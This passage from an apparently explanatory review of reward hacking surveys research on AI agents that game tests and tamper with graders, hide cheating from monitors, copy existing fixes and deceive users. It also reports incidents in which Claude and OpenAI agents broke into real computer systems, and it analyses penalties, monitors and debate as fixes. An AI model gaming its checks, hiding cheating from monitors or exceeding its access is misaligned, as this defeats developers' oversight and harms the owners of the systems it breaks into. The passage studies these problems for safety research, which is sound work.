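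These differences may help explain why inoculation worked so well for Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that it works better for cheating on tests than for imitating Hitler, because the model associates cheating less strongly with evil to begin with. But they did no RL, and Anthropic's tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so it is unclear how much misbehaviour a similar prompt could bring back in Claude.

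### Changing what cheating means beforehand

An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training it is meant to make safe. It would be more convenient to teach a model in advance what cheating means, so that later training is harmless whatever prompts it uses.

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study of whether training a model on descriptions of cheating is enough to change how often it cheats. They wrote two sets of fictional documents, one describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other saying it never does this. Neither set contained demonstrations. They then gave models trained on these documents tasks that invited shortcuts, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

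| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

These changes happened without any reward. Realistic later training removed the most serious effects, including a rare tendency to overwrite tests, though some smaller effects remained. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents and then gave them ordinary fine-tuning, which left them with very little reward-seeking reasoning. When RL then rewarded cheating, the models trained on documents that described Claude as cheating developed substantially more reward-seeking reasoning than the others. The documents had apparently changed what the models would learn from the reward, even though ordinary tests no longer showed much effect after fine-tuning.

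In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried training Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 56,000 invented documents as a safeguard. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, since it defended this view in debates and under hostile instructions, and judged its own cheating more favourably than before. They then used RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by hard-coding answers or by exiting the program before the tests ran.

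The documents did not protect the model. Jose and Stastny scored each trained model from 0 to 1 for misalignment, averaging ten measures that included deceiving users and framing a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and those trained on the documents first scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The documents had caused some misalignment before RL, mostly on a test of whether a model would disrupt monitoring, but leaving out that test did not change the overall result. By contrast, models given a prompt during RL that described cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

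Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing link between cheating and bad character. To check this, they wrote about 19,000 documents making a new claim, that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics (judging acts by their results). After the model was trained on these documents, RL on cheating made it significantly more consequentialist. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone. Documents can therefore shape what a later reward teaches, at least when they don't contradict what the model already associates with the behaviour.

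That explanation is plausible, but the two sets of documents differed in other ways besides whether the link was new. The protective set was also small, at about 200 million tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions. A larger or more specific set might work. The failure still matters for developers because the model's answers about reward hacking were misleading about how it would respond to training.

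### How much of this applies to frontier models?

A model can learn unintended lessons even when every output is graded correctly. What it learns depends on what the reward favours, how the model reached the rewarded output, and how it interprets the behaviour. The evidence that these factors matter in the training of leading models is stronger for some than for others.

The best evidence concerns what the rewarded behaviour means to the model, because Anthropic changed the instructions in its own RL and wider misbehaviour fell sharply. Jose and Stastny found the same effect in an open model, although their RL lasted only 24 steps. AISI's replication with other open models found no measurable benefit from changing the instructions this way, which is known as inoculation. The effect may depend on how strongly a model already associates cheating with being bad, and on whether RL makes it misbehave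 more widely without inoculation.

There is much less evidence about how a model reaches its answers. Azarbal and colleagues used only 146 short solutions and deliberately changed the prompt. Nobody has shown that a perfectly graded RL run on a leading model increases cheating. The concern still applies, because many forms of RL reinforce the reasoning in a successful rollout along with the answer. If thinking about the grader helps a model find correct answers, training with a perfect grader will make it think about the grader more often.

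The agent in CoinRun was tiny, but the same ambiguity arises in models of any size. No set of training tasks can include every situation, and two goals that call for the same behavior in every training task will earn the same reward. A large language model may be more likely to learn the intended goal because its training data includes a lot of text about what people want, but that data also includes a lot about models that cheat.

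## Did changing the reward remove the unwanted behaviour?

When developers notice that a reward has taught an unwanted behaviour, they can change the reward or something else about the training, then retrain the model. The table lists cases where someone did this and reported the result.

| Reward | Change | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' clicks, in GPT-4o | OpenAI restored the previous version | The update's extreme flattery ended | Milder sycophancy in chatbots generally |
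| Refusing harmful requests, in OpenAI's models | Reward for replies that are both helpful and safe | More helpful replies, little or no loss of safety | Refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous |
| Playfulness, in GPT-5.4 | OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data | Fewer goblins from GPT-5.4 | More goblins from GPT-5.5, already in training |
| Persuading a juror | Penalty for each forbidden tactic | 55–57% fewer forbidden tactics | More than 40% of them |
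| Passed tests, in Anthropic's RL | Same reward, but prompts that permit cheating | 75–90% less misbehaviour elsewhere | The cheating itself |
| Passed tests, in Qwen3-Coder-Next | Block on commands that fetch solutions | Almost no cheating, on the developers' inspection | Unknown, for lack of published rates |
| Passed tests, in Qwen-Turbo | Penalty for suspicious actions | Flagged rollouts fell from 37.8% to 1.3% | Any cheating the monitor missed |
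| Passed tests, with a planted loophole | Penalty for detected cheating | Cheating fell from 79% to about 0% with perfect detection | Cheating in one run with a less accurate detector |
| An AI judge's verdict on mathematics | A critic that argues against each solution | The judge stayed reliable for longer | Over half the accuracy gap to training on verified answers |

Some of these repairs changed something other than the reward. Anthropic changed the prompts, and the block on Qwen3-Coder-Next changed what the model could do. The evidence ranges from experiments in which researchers knew exactly which rollouts had cheated to developers reading a sample of transcripts.

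### Taking the shortcut away

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes training an agent to fix bugs in real software projects. Programmers had already fixed many of these bugs, so the agent could often pass the tests by copying a fix from the internet.

Although the team had removed the obvious leaks, such as links to the project's online copy, the agent learned in later stages of RL to restore those links or download the project's history again. Cutting off internet access would have prevented this, but the agent needed it to install packages and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a download tool, and returned a message to the agent that the action was prohibited.

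Without the block, the agent got better at retrieving existing fixes as its abilities grew. The team inspected rollouts from the run with the block by hand and found that cheating had been "effectively eliminated". The agent in that run also learned to work longer, from an average of 50 turns per task to 130. But the team gives no cheating rates for either run, and inspection by hand could have missed cheats that the readers didn't recognise.

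This repair worked by blocking one way to pass the tests, and it left the reward for passing them unchanged. *Maco-RL* (2026), which also covers training coding agents, describes a similar clean-up. Its models had copied solutions from version history, leftover build files and duplicate source folders, so the researchers deleted all of these. They also restored the test files before scoring so that an agent couldn't raise its score by editing them.

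### Penalising the shortcut

A later Qwen paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), reports a repair that did change the reward. During RL, a monitor compared everything the agent did with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the web page of the original fix, and any match triggered a penalty. Periodically, another model reviewed a sample of recent rollouts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added recurring ones to the list.

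The team compared models trained with and without this penalty on three sets of software tasks. The last column below is the sum of the previous two.

| Tasks | Passed, not flagged | Passed, flagged | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
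| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

Passes without a flag rose by 20 percentage points on average, but the overall pass rate fell by almost 8. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the penalty made the model worse.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the same monitor set the penalties and counted the cheats, as in Wei and colleagues' persuasion experiment. Qwen's regular search for new shortcuts reduces the risk of undetected cheating, but the reviewing model can miss cheats too.

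After closing the known leaks, the team also looked at which shortcuts helped agents pass. Rollouts that tampered with the grading software passed 41.5% of the time and those that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3%, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts. This suggests that closing the leaks had stopped tampering from helping, but that retrieval still helped. The comparison is imperfect, because agents may tamper mostly on tasks they would have failed anyway.

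Some tasks were faulty because, for example, their instructions referred to a private discussion or their tests checked for something the instructions never mentioned. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, where a successful cheat gets its largest advantage. When the team used a judge model to filter out the faulty tasks, RL produced better results on two of the three benchmarks and similar results on the third.

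### How accurate does the detector have to be?

Detection errors are easier to study when researchers know which rollouts involved cheating. In one experiment, researchers deliberately left a loophole in the grading of programming problems that let a solution replace the test-running function with its own. They trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, for 200 steps. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 100 steps, and by the end it cheated on about 79% of new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function.

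The researchers tried two ways of using a detector. A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged rollout, while screening leaves the rollout out of the update. Some detectors were artificial, with an accuracy the researchers set. They also tried a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a language model as judge.

| Repair | Detector | Cheating after training |
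|---|---|---|
| None | None | About 79% |
| Loophole closed from the start | None | About 0% |
| Penalty | Perfect | About 0% |
| Screening | Perfect | 0.9% |
| Penalty | Artificial, 90% accurate | 15% on average, with one failed run |
| Penalty | Probe, about 80% accurate | 0% |
| Screening | Probe | One failed run |
| Screening | Language model | Two of three runs failed |
| Inoculation prompting | None | From low to almost complete |

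Screening let some cheating through even with a perfect detector. It removed rollouts that passed only by cheating, but kept those that solved the problem and also replaced the test function. Training on these rollouts strengthened the model's tendency to replace the function. Azarbal and colleagues had likewise found that training on correct solutions could increase cheating.

The probe did better than an artificial detector that was more accurate overall. The probe may have picked up an early sign of cheating, so that the penalty discouraged whatever led to the cheating. The difference could also plausibly be due to chance, because the researchers did only three runs per condition and most runs ended with either no cheating or a lot of it.

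The language-model judge caught roughly 85–95% of cheats, but about half of the work it flagged was honest. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection against cheating, but because of the false alarms, the model being trained learned noticeably less about programming.

### When a penalty favours hidden cheating

Some ways of cheating may also be easier to detect than others. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) asks when a penalty would replace open cheating with hidden cheating, using a mathematical model from evolutionary biology.

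In his model, an AI agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a hidden way or report that the task can't be solved. Success earns a reward of 1, whether it is real or faked. Hochberg compares three repairs:

- **Penalise detected cheating.** Cheating earns nothing if the monitor detects it, but keeps its reward otherwise.
- **Stop paying for cheating.** Cheating earns nothing even if nobody notices it, for example because developers have fixed the tests.
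- **Pay for honest reports.** The penalty stays, and the agent also earns a reward for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved.

Let $d_O$ and $d_K$ be the monitor's chances of detecting open and hidden cheating, $k$ the cost of cheating, and $c$ the extra cost of hiding it. Under a penalty, the average payoffs are

$$u_{\text{open}} = 1 - d_O - k, \qquad u_{\text{hidden}} = 1 - d_K - k - c$$

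In this example, the task can't be solved, and the monitor detects 90% of open cheating but only 30% of hidden cheating. Cheating lowers the payoff by 0.05, and hiding it lowers the payoff by another 0.05. The last column applies if a correct report earns 0.65.

| Action | No repair | Penalty | No pay for cheating | Penalty plus paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
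| Cheat in a hidden way | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the task as unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

Without a repair, the agent has no reason to hide its cheating. The penalty gives it a reason, because hiding lowers its reward by only 0.05 but reduces the chance of detection by 60 percentage points. As hidden cheating replaces open cheating, the share of cheating that the monitor flags falls from 90% to 30%, which could look like success to the developers.

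With these values, losing the reward makes giving up the best option only if the monitor catches more than 90% of hidden cheating. An extra penalty could also work, but here it would have to exceed 2, twice the reward for success, even if the monitor never raised a false alarm. The right penalty depends on how much hidden cheating the monitor misses, which developers can't learn from its flags.

The penalty works better on tasks the agent expects to solve. Suppose honest work on a solvable task reduces the reward by 0.05, leaving 0.95 for success. An agent that is sure it can succeed will prefer this to the 0.60 it could get from hidden cheating. Hidden cheating becomes the better choice only when the agent thinks the task has more than about a 37% chance of being unsolvable.

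Rewarding reports can make an agent give up too soon. If nobody checks the reports, an agent gets more reward by reporting than by working whenever it estimates that a task has more than about a 32% chance of being unsolvable. It would abandon some tasks on which it had a better than even chance of success. Developers can discourage this by checking a sample of reports and giving no reward for false ones, but too many checks would make hidden cheating the best choice again on some uncertain tasks.

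### How far to trust the model

Hochberg assumes that cheating always succeeds unless the monitor detects it, that detection rates stay fixed, and that the agent has learned how likely each kind of task is to be unsolvable. In the basic version, the monitor never flags honest work. Cheating and hiding must also each carry some disadvantage in training, although it isn't obvious what that would be when a reward ignores effort. The option to stop rewarding cheating assumes the most, because developers would have to find and close every loophole.

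The basic model also treats learning on different kinds of task as separate, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. When Hochberg simulated a small shared network, the timing of the repairs began to affect the outcome. In 50 of 100 runs that introduced the reward for reports together with the penalty, the agent was still cheating secretly after 8,000 updates. When reports earned a reward from the start, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting.

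Hochberg says nobody has tested whether his payoff conditions apply to training language models. He cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues found that penalising visible bad reasoning led models to hide it.

However, Hochberg's own analysis of published training runs gives some support to penalties. Other researchers had rewarded two small models for passing visible coding tests, and in most runs they subtracted reward when a probe detected signs of deception. Hochberg compared how often programs passed the visible tests with how often they passed all the tests. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of the 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of the 90 with the largest penalty. The decline is substantial, although these gaps may include ordinary mistakes as well as cheating.

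The probe was a poor guide to which models had improved. It gave low deception scores to 119 of the 266 models trained with a penalty, but 75 of those 119 still had gaps of more than 10 points.

Hochberg therefore recommends a second monitor that plays no part in training. Suppose an agent secretly cheats in 20% of rollouts, and the training monitor catches 30% of these while the second monitor catches 60%. The training monitor will flag 6% of all rollouts and the second will flag 12%, and the difference shows that cheating continues. If the cheating had stopped, both would flag almost nothing. The comparison fails if the second monitor misses the same cases. Qwen's figures come only from the monitor used in training, so they can't rule out this kind of hidden cheating.

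### Making the grader harder to fool

Developers can also improve the grader. The Qwen team had to do this for web pages, since a page can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that don't work. It first tried judge models that looked at screenshots, or at screenshots and code. During RL, the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that opens each page in a browser, clicks and types, and scores what happens. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the agent did better on test tasks.

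Another approach is to show the judge an argument against the solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was right, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge voted. If the solution earned $r$, the critic earned $1 - r$.

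The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. In ordinary training, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up after its peak. That matters for tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A comparison model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

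The debate version also learned more slowly, since it used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. Slower training may partly explain why the judge stayed reliable for longer, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

The critic, too, had an incentive to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can stop a critic from explaining a real mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to game the judge unless researchers restrict them.

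*The Verification Horizon* argues that no single kind of reward for coding agents is enough. A good reward has to scale to large training runs, closely match what people want and be difficult to game. Tests scale well and are fairly difficult to game, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Judge models also scale well and can assess more, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Human experts understand the goal and are hard to fool, but they can't review enough rollouts.

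The Qwen team combines several graders and updates them as the model improves. It concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable. Its experiments support the practice of combining and updating graders better than they support this general claim, because they compare particular graders over limited periods of training.

The team also calls users the most faithful graders, and relatively robust ones, because they judge whether the work was useful to them. GPT-4o's flattery is a counterexample, but Qwen's users were in a better position to judge because they were senior software engineers using a coding assistant for their daily work. They also weren't easily pleased. After the opening request, 20.0% of their messages expressed dissatisfaction and 3.5% approval.

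### What the developers say

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in RL "becomes harder as models advance", as part of its investigation into four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and was expanding its alignment training.

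There are some signs of progress. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that a change in training caused the drop. Anthropic also found that adding alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with its task, but Anthropic could not identify a single cause of that behaviour.

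OpenAI reported a similar failure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but some still get through. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI later found that this sort of cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident. It also says that cheating is hard to separate from legitimate solutions in training, since developers sometimes want agents to find clever shortcuts.

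Tasks that seemed impossible were a large part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI now plans to make wider use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders will reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

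This is close to Hochberg's third repair. In his model, its success would depend on whether an honest report gets more reward than hidden cheating, so a small reward for honesty might not be enough. If the new graders also lower the reward for cheating they detect, training could favour cheating they can't detect.

Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its separate misalignment monitors flag a rollout, so that training doesn't teach models to evade the monitors. This helps keep the monitors informative, but training will still reinforce any cheat that gets past the task's own grader.

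## Can any practical reward teach only what was intended?

Most of the repairs described so far left some of the unwanted behaviour in place. Several researchers argue that this is to be expected, because any reward that developers can compute will differ somewhere from what they want, and models will learn to exploit the difference during training. Some have proved versions of this claim, but how far the proofs apply to real training depends on their premises.

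### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make the true outcome worse. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward it earns. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, so that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

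The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no plan scores higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms.

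That safety disappears once the robot can leave things to chance. The table compares two plans under the supposedly safe proxy.

| Plan | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy scores the first plan higher, although the owner would much prefer the second. Language models also act randomly, since they sample each token from a probability distribution.

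By the theorem, when every such policy is available, only two kinds of reward pair are unhackable. Either one reward is trivial, giving every policy the same score, or the two rewards rank all policies identically. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two sums use different weights, some small shift in behaviour will usually raise one and lower the other. Considering only high-scoring policies doesn't help, because small shifts are still possible among them.

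The exception is a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight ways of cleaning or skipping three rooms. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. However, developers may not be able to find it, or may not want to use it.

Almost any practical reward therefore leaves room for hacking. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach the bad policy, or that the loss will be large if it does. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition is arguably too strict. A robot trained to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward. That makes the proxy reward hackable under their definition, but nobody would worry if the robot only washed dishes.

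They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion needs two further premises, about how likely training is to find harmful policies and how harmful those policies are.

### Rewarding part of what matters

An older argument from economics explains where a loss could come from. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones, as Wang and Huang (2026) recount in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*.

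Suppose a coding model divides one unit of effort between passing tests, $x$, and writing readable code, $y$, so $x + y = 1$. The value of its work is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so the first bit of effort on either adds the most value. Developers reward only $x$.

| Effort on tests | Effort on readability | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
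| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the model starts in the first row, the incomplete reward helps at first, because the model was neglecting tests. Value peaks at an even split and then falls, while the reward keeps rising.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that pursues a fixed reward which leaves out some of what people care about. It proves that this eventually makes people worse off without limit if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and something the reward leaves out must be able to get bad enough. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the reward covered, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

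The coding example doesn't meet the second condition. Effort on readability can't fall below zero, so the loss is at most 0.41. If value were $\ln x + \ln y$ instead, it would be −1.39 at an even split and −4.6 with 99% of the effort on tests, and it would fall without limit as that share approached 100%. The harm an incomplete reward can do therefore depends on what it leaves out. Unreadable code is annoying, but neglected safety checks in software for a power grid could kill people.

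Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to have the agent leave everything the reward doesn't cover unchanged, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard in practice because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. The other is to keep updating the reward so that it covers whatever currently matters most. In the coding example, developers would reward tests until the split was even and then stop. But they have to notice when that happens, and the agent mustn't change things faster than they can react. The agent also mustn't needlessly damage things the reward omits. Without that last assumption, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the agent off immediately.

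### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang apply the economists' argument to AI and call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In their model, an agent responds partly to its reward and partly to what developers really want, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward dominates. They prove that whenever $\lambda$ is above zero and the evaluation misses something, the agent's work is worth less than it could be.

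Applied to the coding example, with passing tests rewarded at its true value, their model gives the following results.

| $\lambda$ | Effort on tests | Value | Loss from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.41 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 23% |

The proof establishes a loss in every row, but the loss in the first row is too small to matter. Developers can't use the proof to determine which row they are in. Its definition of reward hacking is also much broader than usual, since it includes a model that puts slightly too little effort into readability.

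Their argument about tools is more worrying. An agent with five tools can combine them in 10 pairs, and an agent with twenty tools in 190. If a sizeable fraction of these pairs interact in ways that need checking, the number of possible faults grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the fraction of these interactions that developers check falls towards zero.

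Developers could have one grader judge the whole result, which would work if the grader took everything important into account. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the grader is. Their objection fails because $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ is also a single number, and rewarding it would produce exactly the even split that the developers want. For most work, nobody knows how to build a grader that accounts for everything important, but the proof doesn't show that this practical obstacle is permanent.

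They accept that their result doesn't apply where evaluation covers everything, as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) might. The distortion also shrinks when neglected qualities improve along with rewarded ones. For example, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

### How far can training push a proxy?

The rise and fall in the coding example also occurs in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard early account. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They used both RL and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the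 one with the highest score.

Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain according to the large model followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. The gain is greatest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has vanished at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. A penalty for straying from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early.

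A larger language model did not exploit the reward more, although the researchers had expected it to. But they compared only two sizes, and both models were far weaker than today's.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much additional preference data helps. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that training allows, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

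$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

In the simplest case, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling set by the data about 41%. Doubling the ceiling from its level at a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but these again used a model in place of people. The researchers also chose among existing outputs or reweighted them, rather than training the language model itself.

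This limits the benefit of optimisation, but it doesn't imply that harm is unavoidable. Developers who match $K$ to their data can get most of the available gain and then stop optimising. But the formula means they can't expect to solve the problem by collecting more ratings.

Optimizing harder for an imperfect score doesn't always make behavior worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models that generate several possible actions and let a flawed verifier choose. Across all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and slightly reduced violations. In one group of safety tasks, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70%, but the researchers had picked that group because it showed this effect strongly.

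In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that most known reward hacking has been benign and that developers could typically fix it by changing the objective. They are concerned about a much more capable agent, one that understands its environment well enough to find the highest-scoring outcome among a vast number. Developers can convey only limited information about what they want, so that outcome is likely to be one they failed to describe properly. Random behaviour is safe in this model because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

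Marklund and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes and an agent that finds the best policy for it. Current training doesn't fully meet these conditions, because developers revise rewards and models miss many opportunities to earn more reward, as Yudelson and Ivanov's models did in the maze. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Their work therefore gives reason to worry about what stronger optimisation could do, but it doesn't show that every reward is already dangerous.

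### Does caution help?

If too much optimisation causes the damage, developers could limit the optimisation. In a talk called *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Cassidy Laidlaw proposes training on a proxy with a penalty for departing from an existing model's behaviour. Laidlaw argues that if the proxy correlates with the true reward for that behaviour, a suitable penalty guarantees that training increases the true reward, even though nobody can measure it directly. In tests that included training on human preferences, the method did better than the usual penalties.

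*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that worst-case guarantees are impossible in many reasonable settings. The two results are compatible, because a proxy can correlate well with the true reward on average and still be badly wrong in rare cases. Developers therefore have more reason for optimism if they can accept occasional failures.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026) reported that caution can backfire. The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, producing three versions with weaker or stronger penalties for departing from the original model. They then trained each version further on mathematics problems, with three small reward models scoring its answers. The damage, measured as the total amount by which reward exceeded actual accuracy during this second stage, was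 31.1 for the version with the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the one with the strongest.

The evidence is weak. Three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The strength of the first penalty also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the versions differed in more than their early training. And the measure counts only the moments when the reward was ahead, although the researchers calculated that it was behind for most of the run.

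The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that caution makes a model's answers less varied and moves them outside the range of the reward models' training data. But the three versions were almost equally varied in their word choices, and the most cautious one's answers were closest to that training data. The study gives developers a reason to test whether caution works, but not to abandon it.

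### Checks that cost something

Developers can also add safety checks to an imperfect reward, but the checkers respond to incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the economics of law enforcement. In its model, a solver can earn reward with a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor weighs the resources needed for monitoring against the value of catching such an answer.

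An invented example shows why rewarding an auditor for catching cheats can leave some cheating in place. The solver gets no extra reward for an honest answer, gains 1 point for an undetected cheat and loses 3 for a detected one. The auditor loses 1 point for each check and gains 5 for each cheat it finds, and its checks are never wrong. The solver therefore gains from cheating only if the auditor checks fewer than 25% of answers, and the auditor gains from checking only if more than 20% of answers are cheats. If cheating falls below 20%, the auditor does better to stop checking, and the solver then gains from cheating again. In the only stable balance, the auditor checks 25% of answers and 20% of all answers are dishonest.

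Harsher penalties don't reduce cheating here. If the penalty for a detected cheat were 9 instead of 3, the auditor would need to check only 10% of answers to deter cheating, but 20% of answers would still be cheats at the balance. The developers would do better to set the rate of checks themselves, which with a penalty of 3 means anything above 25%. If each check detected only 60% of cheats, they would have to check about 42% of answers. This assumes the solver can't switch to cheats that are harder to detect, as the agent in Hochberg's model can.

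Combining several imperfect checks can catch cheating that one check alone would miss. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes running each proposed code change in a separate environment, so that an agent couldn't carry its tampering over to the tests. When a change passed, a judge model examined it for signs of cheating, and any hack it found earned no reward. Other judges looked for inconsistent grades on nearly identical changes. If tests let through 10% of cheats and a judge misses 20% of those, only 2% earn a reward. But if the judge misses the same cheats as the tests, the figure stays near 10%. By the theorem, the combined reward is still hackable, but developers may care more about reducing the share of cheats that earn a reward from 10% to 2%.

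Training on average reward can also teach an agent to stop checking for danger. *TAP* (2026), a method for training agents on real-world tasks, considers an agent that can act directly or check first. Checking always lowers reward by 0.3. Acting directly causes harm 10% of the time, and each harm lowers reward by 1.5, so the average loss is only 0.15 and training teaches the agent to skip the check. A cautious user might consider that gamble as bad as a certain loss of 0.53, and would want the check.

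The proposed fix is to give rare bad outcomes more weight in training. In this example, developers could also set the penalty for harm above 3. Either change can correct what the model learns by changing what training aims for, provided developers know that the rare harm exists.

### Trivial and welcome lessons

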